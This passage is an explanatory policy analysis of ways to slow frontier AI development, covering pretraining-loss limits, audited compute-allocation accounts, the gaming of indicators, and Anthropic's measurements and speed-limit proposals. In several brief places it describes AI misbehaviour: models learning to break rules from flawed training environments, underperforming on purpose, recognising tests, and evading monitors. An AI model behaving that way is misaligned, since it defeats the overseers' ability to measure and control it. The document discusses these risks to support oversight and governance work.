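GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

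These comparisons show that loss cannot rank finished models. They are weaker evidence about whether a limit would slow progress, because OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 none of the reasoning training that made o3 strong, and a model with a lower loss might have gained more from it. To address that question directly, Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and its release date. With loss held constant, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval 35 to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall.

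At these rates, a gain of 20 points, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, would take 1.5 years without a limit and 2.9 years with one. Ivanov treated this slowdown as the most a limit could achieve. The 19 models he studied came out over only 18 months, when developers were also free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, developers would put more money and staff into later training and into running models for longer on each question, so capability would probably rise faster than 6.9 points a year. He was also unsure whether the result holds for the leading companies' private models.

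More worryingly, Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into an AI researcher better than any human, which could then find ways to build smarter systems without crossing the limit.

Kaplan's last objection was that the shift toward reinforcement learning might make development more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of environments, simulated tasks that reward the model, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed environments helped cause some recent incidents. If an environment rewards a model for finishing a task by breaking a rule, the model learns to break rules, and measuring loss better would not prevent this. The evidence is credible because it reflects badly on Anthropic's own training, but it only concerns reinforcement learning. Pachocki's concern was that better pretraining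 makes models harder to monitor. Nobody has compared the two dangers, so it is unclear whether a limit that moved effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning would make people safer.

### Stored progress and the case for a limit

A limit on trained models does not stop research into better training methods. Companies would keep finding improvements they could not use, a build-up that Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. Researchers estimated in 2025 that algorithmic efficiency was improving sixfold a year. At that rate, six months of stored improvements would make the same compute about 2.4 times as effective. A company that broke the agreement, or any company once the limit was lifted, could then make up much of the delay in a single training run. Someone could also steal the stored methods, and Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, thought that theft by China would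 probably end the whole effort.

Larsen and colleagues still support the limit. They argue that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained beforehand, which need not happen if the limit lasts or companies lift it gradually. Other ways to slow development have the same problem, since a company that promises to use less compute for research can later shift it back. They expect people to notice the worst manipulation and improve the standard, and they think the limit's failure to cover reinforcement learning is a reason to add further limits. They would much prefer a version that also restricted research into pretraining methods.

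Their support depends on having a reasonable third party to judge compliance. A common limit also has an advantage over separate promises, because no developer would fall behind the others by stopping if they all stopped at the same point. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

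Stein-Perlman is much less favourable. He thinks developers could easily raise their models' loss while barely hurting the abilities they care about, and he would rather limit the compute that companies use or delay the use of new models. Manheim considers loss harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives, though he agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough. He would prefer to stop all training until developers agree on rules.

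Press reports made the two companies sound further apart than they are. According to Faisal's summary, Kaplan thought the brake would not work, but Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's article and described drawbacks that a complete system would have to reduce. Pachocki had asked from the start for limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan would add the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A limit on finished models would have applied to o3 as well as GPT-4.5, but it would rely on capability scores, which depend on the choice of tests and how developers run them.

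The proposal still lacks a number for the first limit and a definition of the milestone that would let developers pass it. Pachocki acknowledged that loss is not tied to any test of what a model can do, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The milestone may be even harder to define. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone has a way to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue. Developers would also need a reliable test of monitoring at the stage when Pachocki expects models to get better at recognizing tests.

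## Counting how developers divide their computing power

A limit on pretraining loss would not restrain a company that improved its models in other ways. Some researchers therefore want to limit the share of its computing power that a company uses to make AI more capable by any method. This share is based on all the company's computing in a given period, while training compute counts only the operations used to train a single model and leaves out most of the experiments that led to it.

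To show how much those experiments matter, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli points out that companies have a strong incentive to buy more compute for researchers who become more productive, and calculates that AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half when the effect of this extra compute is excluded. The result depends on how far Anthropic acted on that incentive, but it is a reason for regulators to look at research compute as well as the models it produces.

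### From machine logs to a published account

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost any plan to slow AI development needs an audited account of how companies use their chips. Even a rule that isn't about compute, such as a required delay before staff may use a new model, fails if the company can run that model on unmonitored chips.

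*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could produce such an account. The company would start with a database of every job that runs on its chips, measured in chip-hours. For a research job, the entry would list the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For a customer's request, it would list the account, the model, the number of tokens, whether the exchange is later used for training, and the transcript, unless the company has promised that customer not to store anything.

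The company then converts all its chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. The measure used for the conversion can change the result considerably. An H20, the chip Nvidia designed for China, is worth 0.15 of an H100 by arithmetic speed but 1.19 by memory bandwidth. If a Chinese company serves customers on 10,000 H100s and uses 10,000 H20s to generate text for reinforcement learning, research takes 13% of its compute by arithmetic speed and 54% by memory bandwidth. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios so that outsiders can see which measure they chose.

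Next, AI models and staff sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that do not. Capabilities work includes experimenting on algorithms, preparing data, training stronger models and running models internally for any of these purposes. The company also estimates how much of its compute sat idle, for example as spare chips or newly delivered racks.

Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the shares, its method and an estimate of its error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects, chosen at random from those it had classified as not improving capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a fraction f of the compute in that category were really used for capabilities work, the chance that at least one of the 30 descriptions came from a mislabelled project would be 1 − (1 − f)^30. This is 96% if a tenth of the compute is mislabelled and 45%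 if a fiftieth is. Readers would still have to recognise a mislabelled project from the company's own description.

Finally, an independent auditor checks the account. According to Lifland, the auditor must confirm that the visible compute matches the published shares and that the company is using no other compute. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first publish the accounts in the safety plans that California requires, and later in documents that carry real liability, such as their financial reports. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully if false ones could bring penalties.

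### How one category moves the total

Dean and Larsen illustrate the account with invented shares for a company before and after it slows down:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, exchanges not used in training | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, exchanges used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
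| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Total for capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |

The total counts both capabilities research and the customer exchanges that the company trains on. If the company decides to train on a quarter of its customer exchanges, the total rises from 66% to 69% in the first case and from 20% to 32% in the second, even though its chips do exactly the same work for customers. If an auditor instead finds that half of the other research also improves models, the totals become 68% and 25.5%.

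The classification therefore matters much more after the slowdown, because compute moves from capabilities research into neighbouring categories. It also matters more to the company. Under a limit of 15%, a company that uses 20% of its compute for capabilities research could comply by cutting that work by a quarter or by describing five percentage points of it as safety research.

In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Going from 66% to 15% divides capabilities compute by 4.4, which a company would take about 15 months to make up if its total compute grew 3.4-fold a year. Its research compute would therefore stay about 15 months behind that of an unrestricted rival of the same size. Larsen and Dean consider a year too short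 to make AI safe and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable. They published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any of its details.

### What counts as improving capabilities

Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026) say in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that these activities should be defined so that cutting the compute spent on them slows progress substantially, even when companies adjust or redescribe their work to escape the label. They also say reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

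The simplest definition that meets all these conditions counts everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield allow exemptions because companies can then use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because customers' access to models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. They would drop the exemptions for "narrow safety activities" or "narrow product development" if these proved too hard to judge.

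They prefer false positives, meaning harmless work that counts as capabilities work, to false negatives. Wrongly including a safety project uses up some of the company's allowance, but wrongly excluding a productive line of research lets the company move as much compute there as it likes, and the limit stops working. They also ignore activities that use very little compute, which spares auditors many small disputes. A small experiment can still produce a valuable idea, but the company would need its restricted compute to test the idea at scale.

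Safety research is the most disputed case. Suppose a team writes a program to remove instructions for making weapons from training data. If the program also removes badly written text, the next model will be both safer and more capable. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, the whole project counts as capabilities work, so a company close to its limit might cancel it. Under a looser rule, the company could count most of its data-quality work as safety research.

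*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) offers another reason to care about this overlap. In Gan's economic model, a developer divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Fixing the safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside in the model, unless safety research also advances capabilities.

Gan also finds that compute for safety research can be taken from customers. In Gan's model, making this shift early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the starting assumption. The best rule that also cut capabilities research did less than one percentage point better. This conflicts with Dean and Larsen's example, in which customers receive most of the compute that leaves research. Gan assumed the starting probabilities and how quickly safety research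 produces results, so the percentages are illustrative. The result still supports tracking the safety share separately, since a company could meet a limit on capabilities research just by using more of its compute to serve customers.

Customer use that feeds into training is easier to classify in principle, because the company knows which exchanges it trains on. Dean and Larsen also count exchanges that a model paraphrases before training. Use by a customer who does AI research with the company's model and shares the results with the company is harder to classify, because the log would record it as an ordinary sale.

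Other proposals avoid some of these disputes by sorting compute into fewer categories. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause, which regulators could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to run models. The Effective Altruism Forum post *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on companies' internal research compute. An auditor would then only have to separate research from serving customers, and the example company's figure would be 68% before the slowdown, however its safety work was classified. But safety research would compete with capabilities research for the same allowance.

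The think tank IFP prefers a narrower rule that would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and encourage companies to move compute and staff elsewhere only after a threshold is passed. This would leave most research unaffected, but officials would have to make finer distinctions than under the other proposals.

### Anthropic's three measurements

Some figures of this kind already exist. In September 2026, days after its chief executive called on leading developers to slow down, Anthropic published three measurements of its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The summary *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박, 2026), on a Korean programmers' forum, lists what outsiders would need to verify each one:

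| Measurement | Anthropic's figures | What a check would need |
|---|---|---|
| AI research that Claude leads | 26% in August 2026 | A common method, and an outside test of the AI model that grades the work |
| Oversight of AI agents | Monitors covered 100% of actions in August and blocked 0.002% | The detection rate for known failures, and independent attempts to get past the monitors |
| Compute for safety research | 6% of AI research compute, 13 to 20 July | Published definitions, and a rerun of the classifier on a random sample |

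The news report *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* (杨) explains that AI "leads" when people give only high-level instructions and supervise while AI does most of the work. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. It reached at least the next level down, "collaborates", in more than 90% of the work, and was fully autonomous in none. The jump from under 1% to 26% may overstate how abruptly the work changed. If AI did slightly more of each task every month, many tasks could cross the line between two levels at about the same time.

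The oversight figures cover more than a billion decisions by AI agents. About 30,000 of these agents were working at once on Anthropic's most widely used internal platform. The monitors blocked roughly one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in all, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week. A low blocking rate could result from well-behaved agents or from monitors that miss most bad behaviour, so an outsider would need to know how often the monitors catch failures that testers have planted or already know about.

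The company in Dean and Larsen's example uses 4 of its 68 research points for other research, or 5.9%, almost the same as Anthropic's compute figure of 6%. But a strict definition would exclude safety work that also improves models. If half of Anthropic's safety compute went to such work, its figure would fall to 3%. The published figure also covers only one week.

Sources can disagree even about what a published share measures. 杨 and the Korean summary report that safety used 12% of the compute within AI-led research, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives 12% as AI-led research's share of all research compute. Only the first reading is about safety, and it suggests that AI-led work was unusually focused on it.

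Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). It plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk staff. It also expects the figures to change if companies coordinate a slowdown.

METR's study of Anthropic gives some idea of how such access might work. METR had the right to disclose when Anthropic redacted evidence and whether the findings depended on that evidence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to models and the tokens to run them. An auditor who had to approve a company's accounts every two weeks would need more staff and probably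 steadier funding, which should not come from the company.

### Machine logs and research surveys

National surveys of research spending have had many of the same problems for decades. The Frascati Manual has to separate development from ordinary production, much as Westover and Sheffield have to separate capabilities research from product work, and both leave some cases to judgement. Both classifications also give firms a reason to relabel their work once money or permission depends on the result, as happened with the Chinese firms that sought a tax cut.

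Like research intensity, a share of compute also has the weakness of changing with its denominator. The example company with 20% for capabilities could reach 15% without cutting any research if it bought a third more compute and used all of it to serve customers. Whether that is evasion depends on the purpose of the rule. Customers would benefit, but research would continue at the same speed. A limit on the absolute amount of research compute would prevent this, though officials would have to decide how the limit should vary with a company's size.

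Machine use is nevertheless much easier to audit than staff time. A scientist who spends the morning on a product and the afternoon on research can only estimate the split, often months later. Computers record each job as it runs, and the hours must add up to a known total. A company with 100,000 chips, for example, has 33.6 million chip-hours to account for in two weeks, including idle time. An auditor can check that total against delivery records and electricity use, and can reclassify a random sample of jobs to see whether the results match the company's.

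The logs are less helpful for determining the purpose of the work. An entry that lists the code and data of a training run does not show whether a safer model was the aim or a by-product, so the auditor has to rely on project descriptions and interviews.

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could verify a slowdown if companies tried to get around it. They worry most about research on computers outside the company's accounts and about misclassified capabilities work, because both can happen without anyone deciding to deceive. Staff who know the company is close to its limit may describe borderline projects more favourably. Dean and Larsen estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure.

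If this means 6% of the reported figure, a company that reported 15% could be at 15.9%, which would hardly matter. If it means six points of the company's total compute, the true share could be 21%. By the formula Tadepalli uses, 40% more research compute makes software progress about 16% faster with the same labour, and faster still if the hidden compute also ran AI researchers. Under the second reading, a regulator would have to set the limit at 9% to be sure no company went above 15%.

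## Ways to keep an indicator reliable once rules depend on it

The Bank of England's equation for broad money broke down within a couple of years of the Bank relying on it, although nobody had cheated. People who write rules for AI can expect similar trouble and plan for it. Their proposals draw on six safeguards: using a number only to decide which models to examine, combining several measures, keeping tests secret or changing them often, bringing in outside auditors, revising rules on a schedule, and setting limits below the level that worries regulators. These safeguards address different kinds of failure, and some have a much longer track record than others.

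### A number that only starts a review

Heim and Koessler wanted a compute threshold to trigger tests, whose results would decide what happens next. This limits the harm from regressional failure, because a harmless model with a misleadingly high reading would be reviewed, not banned. It also gives developers less reason to game the threshold, since staying below it would spare them only a few weeks of tests. Chinese firms and Nvidia had more to gain. The Chinese firms relabelled costs to reach a threshold that could save them a tenth of their profits, and Nvidia redesigned its chips to stay within a limit because exceeding it meant losing a large market.

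Doctors have long used screening tests this way, taking more images or a tissue sample after a suspicious mammogram before they treat anyone. Over time they learn which patients had cancer, so they know how often the screening test is wrong, but an AI regulator would rarely find out which of the models it never examined were dangerous. The EU's version is too new to have a track record.

### Two filters, joined by "either" or "both"

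A second measure can find dangerous models that the first one misses, depending on how the rule combines them. Suppose that developers release 125 models in a year, of which 25 are dangerous. A compute threshold flags 20 of the dangerous models and 20 of the harmless ones, while a capability test flags 20 of the dangerous models and 10 of the harmless ones. If the two measures make their mistakes independently within each group, a rule that applies to models flagged by either measure would cover, on average, 24 dangerous models and 28 harmless ones. A rule that applies only to models flagged by both would cover 16 dangerous models and 2 harmless ones.

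If a model needs a review when either filter flags it, the regulator misses only the dangerous models that both filters miss, or 0.2 × 0.2 × 25 = 1. If both filters must flag it, the regulator reviews 0.8 × 0.8 × 25 = 16 dangerous models and misses 9. The last column of the table shows the results once developers have learned to pass the capability test, so that it flags only 5 of the 25 dangerous models.

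| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models reviewed | Dangerous models missed once developers can pass the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Test alone | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Either | 1 | 28 | 4 |
| Both | 9 | 2 | 21 |

Requiring review when a model either exceeds the compute threshold or fails the test is much harder to evade than requiring it only when a model does both. Under the "both" rule, a developer can avoid review by staying under the threshold or passing the test, whichever is easier. The "either" rule requires 52 reviews a year instead of 18. If each review took ten weeks of one person's time, the regulator would need about eleven full-time reviewers instead of four.

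California and New York impose their heaviest duties only on developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. The EU's rule is closer to requiring either of two conditions, since the Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if officials learn that it is dangerous.

The example depends on the two filters failing independently. If both missed the same five models, the "either" rule would still miss all five. Italy required candidates for professorships to pass two of three thresholds, but self-citation raised both the number of citations and the h-index, so combining them gave little protection. A limit on pretraining loss would add little to a threshold that counts only pretraining compute, because neither reflects what a model learns after pretraining. Compute and capability tests are a better pair, because a model that underperforms on purpose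 doesn't change the compute recorded in the machine logs, and a more efficient algorithm reduces compute without lowering the test score.

Someone also has to act when the measures disagree. The essay *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, *Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026) describes how the Hubble telescope was launched in 1990 with a mirror about two microns out of shape, because the instrument that confirmed its shape had a calibration error. NASA's investigators found that two cruder tests had shown the flaw before launch, but the contractor had discounted them as less accurate.

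### Hidden and changing tests

Secret or fresh questions protect against leakage. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option on a popular multiple-choice benchmark 57% of the time. Knowing a subject would seldom let someone reproduce a wrong answer that the question's writer had invented, so the result suggests that GPT-4 had seen many of the questions in training. The report recommends tests with new questions every month, tests that a program generates on the spot, and hidden questions under strict access controls.

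Of the six safeguards, keeping test questions private and replacing them regularly has the most direct evidence in AI, since some models have scored lower on newly written questions than on the familiar questions they were modelled on. But outsiders cannot look for mistakes in questions they cannot see, and testers have to rerun old models on each new set to keep scores comparable. Developers may also have access to unpublished questions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's unpublished problems and had access to most of the problems and solutions. New questions also don't prevent a model from recognising a test by its artificial style.

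### Auditors who answer for false reports

Auditors protect against false or selective reporting if the company they audit does not control them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

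Anthropic's outside reviewers do not yet have that kind of independence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* relied on access that Anthropic chose to grant. The company let METR read five passages missing from the public report and answered more than two dozen questions.

Legal liability would penalize false reports, but it works better for facts than for forecasts. A court can establish that a company trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and reported 9 × 10^24, but it would struggle to show that a company lied about expecting progress to stay below twice the old pace. Liability may also lead companies' lawyers to replace precise figures with vague ones.

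The threat of punishment alone did not stop Volkswagen from illegally programming its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Researchers exposed the cheating by measuring exhaust on the road, where the software did not detect a test. An auditor of AI could likewise compare a model's test results with logs of its behaviour in ordinary use.

### Revision dates and safety margins

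Scheduled revision keeps a threshold from becoming outdated. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold left unchanged for a year would end up six times too high, while one revised every three months would never be more than about 1.6 times too high. But frequent changes make it hard for developers to plan a training run, and each one gives companies another chance to lobby. When Australia's government tried to drop publication counts from its funding formula, the universities that benefited from the counts helped to keep them.

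The Leiden Manifesto asked evaluators to update their indicators regularly. Gasser and colleagues go further and want every major evaluation framework to expire unless someone shows that it still works. An expiry date forces a review, but a company that dislikes a duty could escape it by delaying the renewal. Lawmakers could prevent this by having a stricter rule take effect on that date. American medical regulation offers a gentler precedent, letting the maker of an AI device set out in advance which changes it will make after approval and how it will check them.

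A safety margin protects against honest error. The EU accepts compute estimates within 30% of the true total, so to be sure of examining every model above 10^25 operations, it would have to examine every model with a reported total above 7 × 10^24. Some of these could have used as little as 5.4 × 10^24. The size of a margin is largely a guess, because nobody has measured where danger begins in AI the way engineers can measure the load that breaks a beam. A margin also does not prevent avoidance, since a developer can design a model to fall just below 7 × 10^24 as easily as just below 10^25.

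### Tests that need testing

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that these repairs are necessary but cannot last, because measurement of AI is "inherently unstable". A school that teaches to the test has to study the test and change its lessons. They write that AI needs no such human step, because a benchmark can become part of the reward a model learns to maximise. They overstate this when they describe models as adapting during the evaluation itself. Running a test does not normally change a model's parameters, and the adaptation comes when a developer trains the next version on similar tasks. This process is still much faster than in a school, and models that recognise tests shorten it further.

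They conclude that regulators should watch the tests as closely as the models. A standing body would look for four warning signs:

- scores that suddenly reach the top of the scale,
- shrinking differences between the best models,
- benchmark gains without matching gains in real use,
- test questions in training data.

Before replacing a failed test, this body would ask why people had trusted it. It would need far more information about models after release, which a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found to be the weakest part of current practice.

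The warning signs are ambiguous. For example, the best models' scores on a benchmark also converge when all of them have mastered the material. Comparing test results with real use works for coding assistants, whose failures appear every day. It hardly works for the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, because nobody can wait for enough cases to check the test. Gasser and colleagues acknowledge that existing institutions cannot do this work, so their central proposal is untested.

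### Automatic triggers or continuing assessment

If tests become less reliable over time, a rule triggered automatically by a score will sometimes be triggered by a misleading one. Sarma and colleagues advise against treating AI indicators as "trip wires". They note that AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, yet policy did not change dramatically after any one of these milestones. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, experts dispute what it means when a model crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances. They think indicators should instead give officials a shared vocabulary for continuing assessment.

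They do want triggers for reconsidering plans, such as AI automating a substantial part of more than 50% of AI research. Such a trigger is hard to apply, as Anthropic's own figures show. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development and at least collaborated in more than 90%. Anthropic was either about halfway to the trigger or well past it, depending on whether collaboration counts as substantial automation.

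The same history also supports the opposite conclusion, since officials who were free to assess each milestone mostly did nothing. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against a popular form of discretion, in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Nobody knows how to make a convincing safety argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to let development continue. Westover thinks companies would probably continue as before, but with the auditors' approval. Auditors might also favour some companies over others. And a rule that stops development only when danger is close assumes that development can be stopped in time.

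Westover prefers rules that require little judgment, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research. Westover's ideal would be a competent organisation that weighs everything at each moment, rejected only because nobody could agree on one or write it into law. Westover and RAND therefore disagree mostly about how far to trust existing institutions.

Export controls on chips have shown problems with both fixed limits and official discretion. Nvidia designed chips to fit under the limits, and officials who were free to respond took at least a year to close each gap. Regulators could combine the two approaches by setting a minimum standard in law and letting an agency tighten it but not loosen it.

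### Amodei's outline for a law

One part of the legislation that Anthropic's chief executive proposed in November 2026 works like this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles:

| Principle | What companies or the government would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess each new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, and publish serious incidents |
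| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or organisations they license, test models, and the government can block releases, training and internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with roughly the access of an employee check whether safety practices work as the company describes them |
| Speed limit | A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a significantly better model to improve future ones, and an agency can lengthen the wait |
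| Pacing | An agency blocks models that reach set capability levels without matching safety and security |

This goes well beyond what Anthropic asked for in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which was published test results, regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator. In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) compares the embedded evaluators to bank examiners who work on site, and thinks that the power to stop training comes close to a licence to train. Passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm even if they had complied with every rule. A developer that could be sued for carelessness would gain less from keeping a model just under a threshold.

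The speed limit relies on the calendar, which is harder to manipulate than a test score, and machine logs could show whether a company had used a model too soon. The weak point is the phrase "significantly greater capabilities". If the wait began only when a model gained five points on a capability index over the previous version, a company that finished a new version every month, each two points better than the last, would never have to wait. Comparing each version with the last model that had served its waiting period would close this gap, since the third version would be six points ahead.

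### The 14-day trial and its critics

Anthropic has started a shorter version of the speed limit on its own. It will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on improving later models until 14 days after training it. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen the waiting period.

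In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculated that if six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it, the trial would gain 84 days, or 14 per generation. He thinks a company in this position should stop altogether, whatever its competitors do.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the typical delay from each measure:

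| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, which is generous because a company could split its gains. Six weeks without pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue. These figures come from a model of events that have never happened, so the ranking of the measures is more trustworthy than the numbers. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, along with a limit on the compute that companies use for capabilities research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate the two tools about equally and would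 ideally combine them, since the compute limit slows progress at once and the wait has a more lasting effect.

Others object to who is proposing the rules. After Amodei's first essay on the subject, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei answers that Congress should write the rules. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on capability but, as Parekh notes, named nobody to enforce them. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside his company.

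### Agreeing on where the lines go

Even an agency with all these powers would need to know which number to use, and experts disagree. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, finds three camps among researchers on compute thresholds. One supports them if regulators design them well, another rejects them as a poor proxy for risk, and the third accepts them only in combination with measures closer to the risk. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to look for common ground through a standing working group, debates, and surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

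The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists reach conclusions through long discussion without voting, use fixed terms for degrees of likelihood and can veto governments' edits to the summary. Its reports give climate negotiators a shared starting point. Critics say its search for agreement plays down extreme outcomes, which are what AI experts disagree about most.

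The climate panel also publishes its main reports only every five years or so. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, it would fall by a factor of 6^5, or nearly 8,000, between reports. Researchers could more usefully agree on how to recalculate a threshold, including which tests to run, how often, and how much error to allow, and leave the current value to an agency that can change it within weeks.
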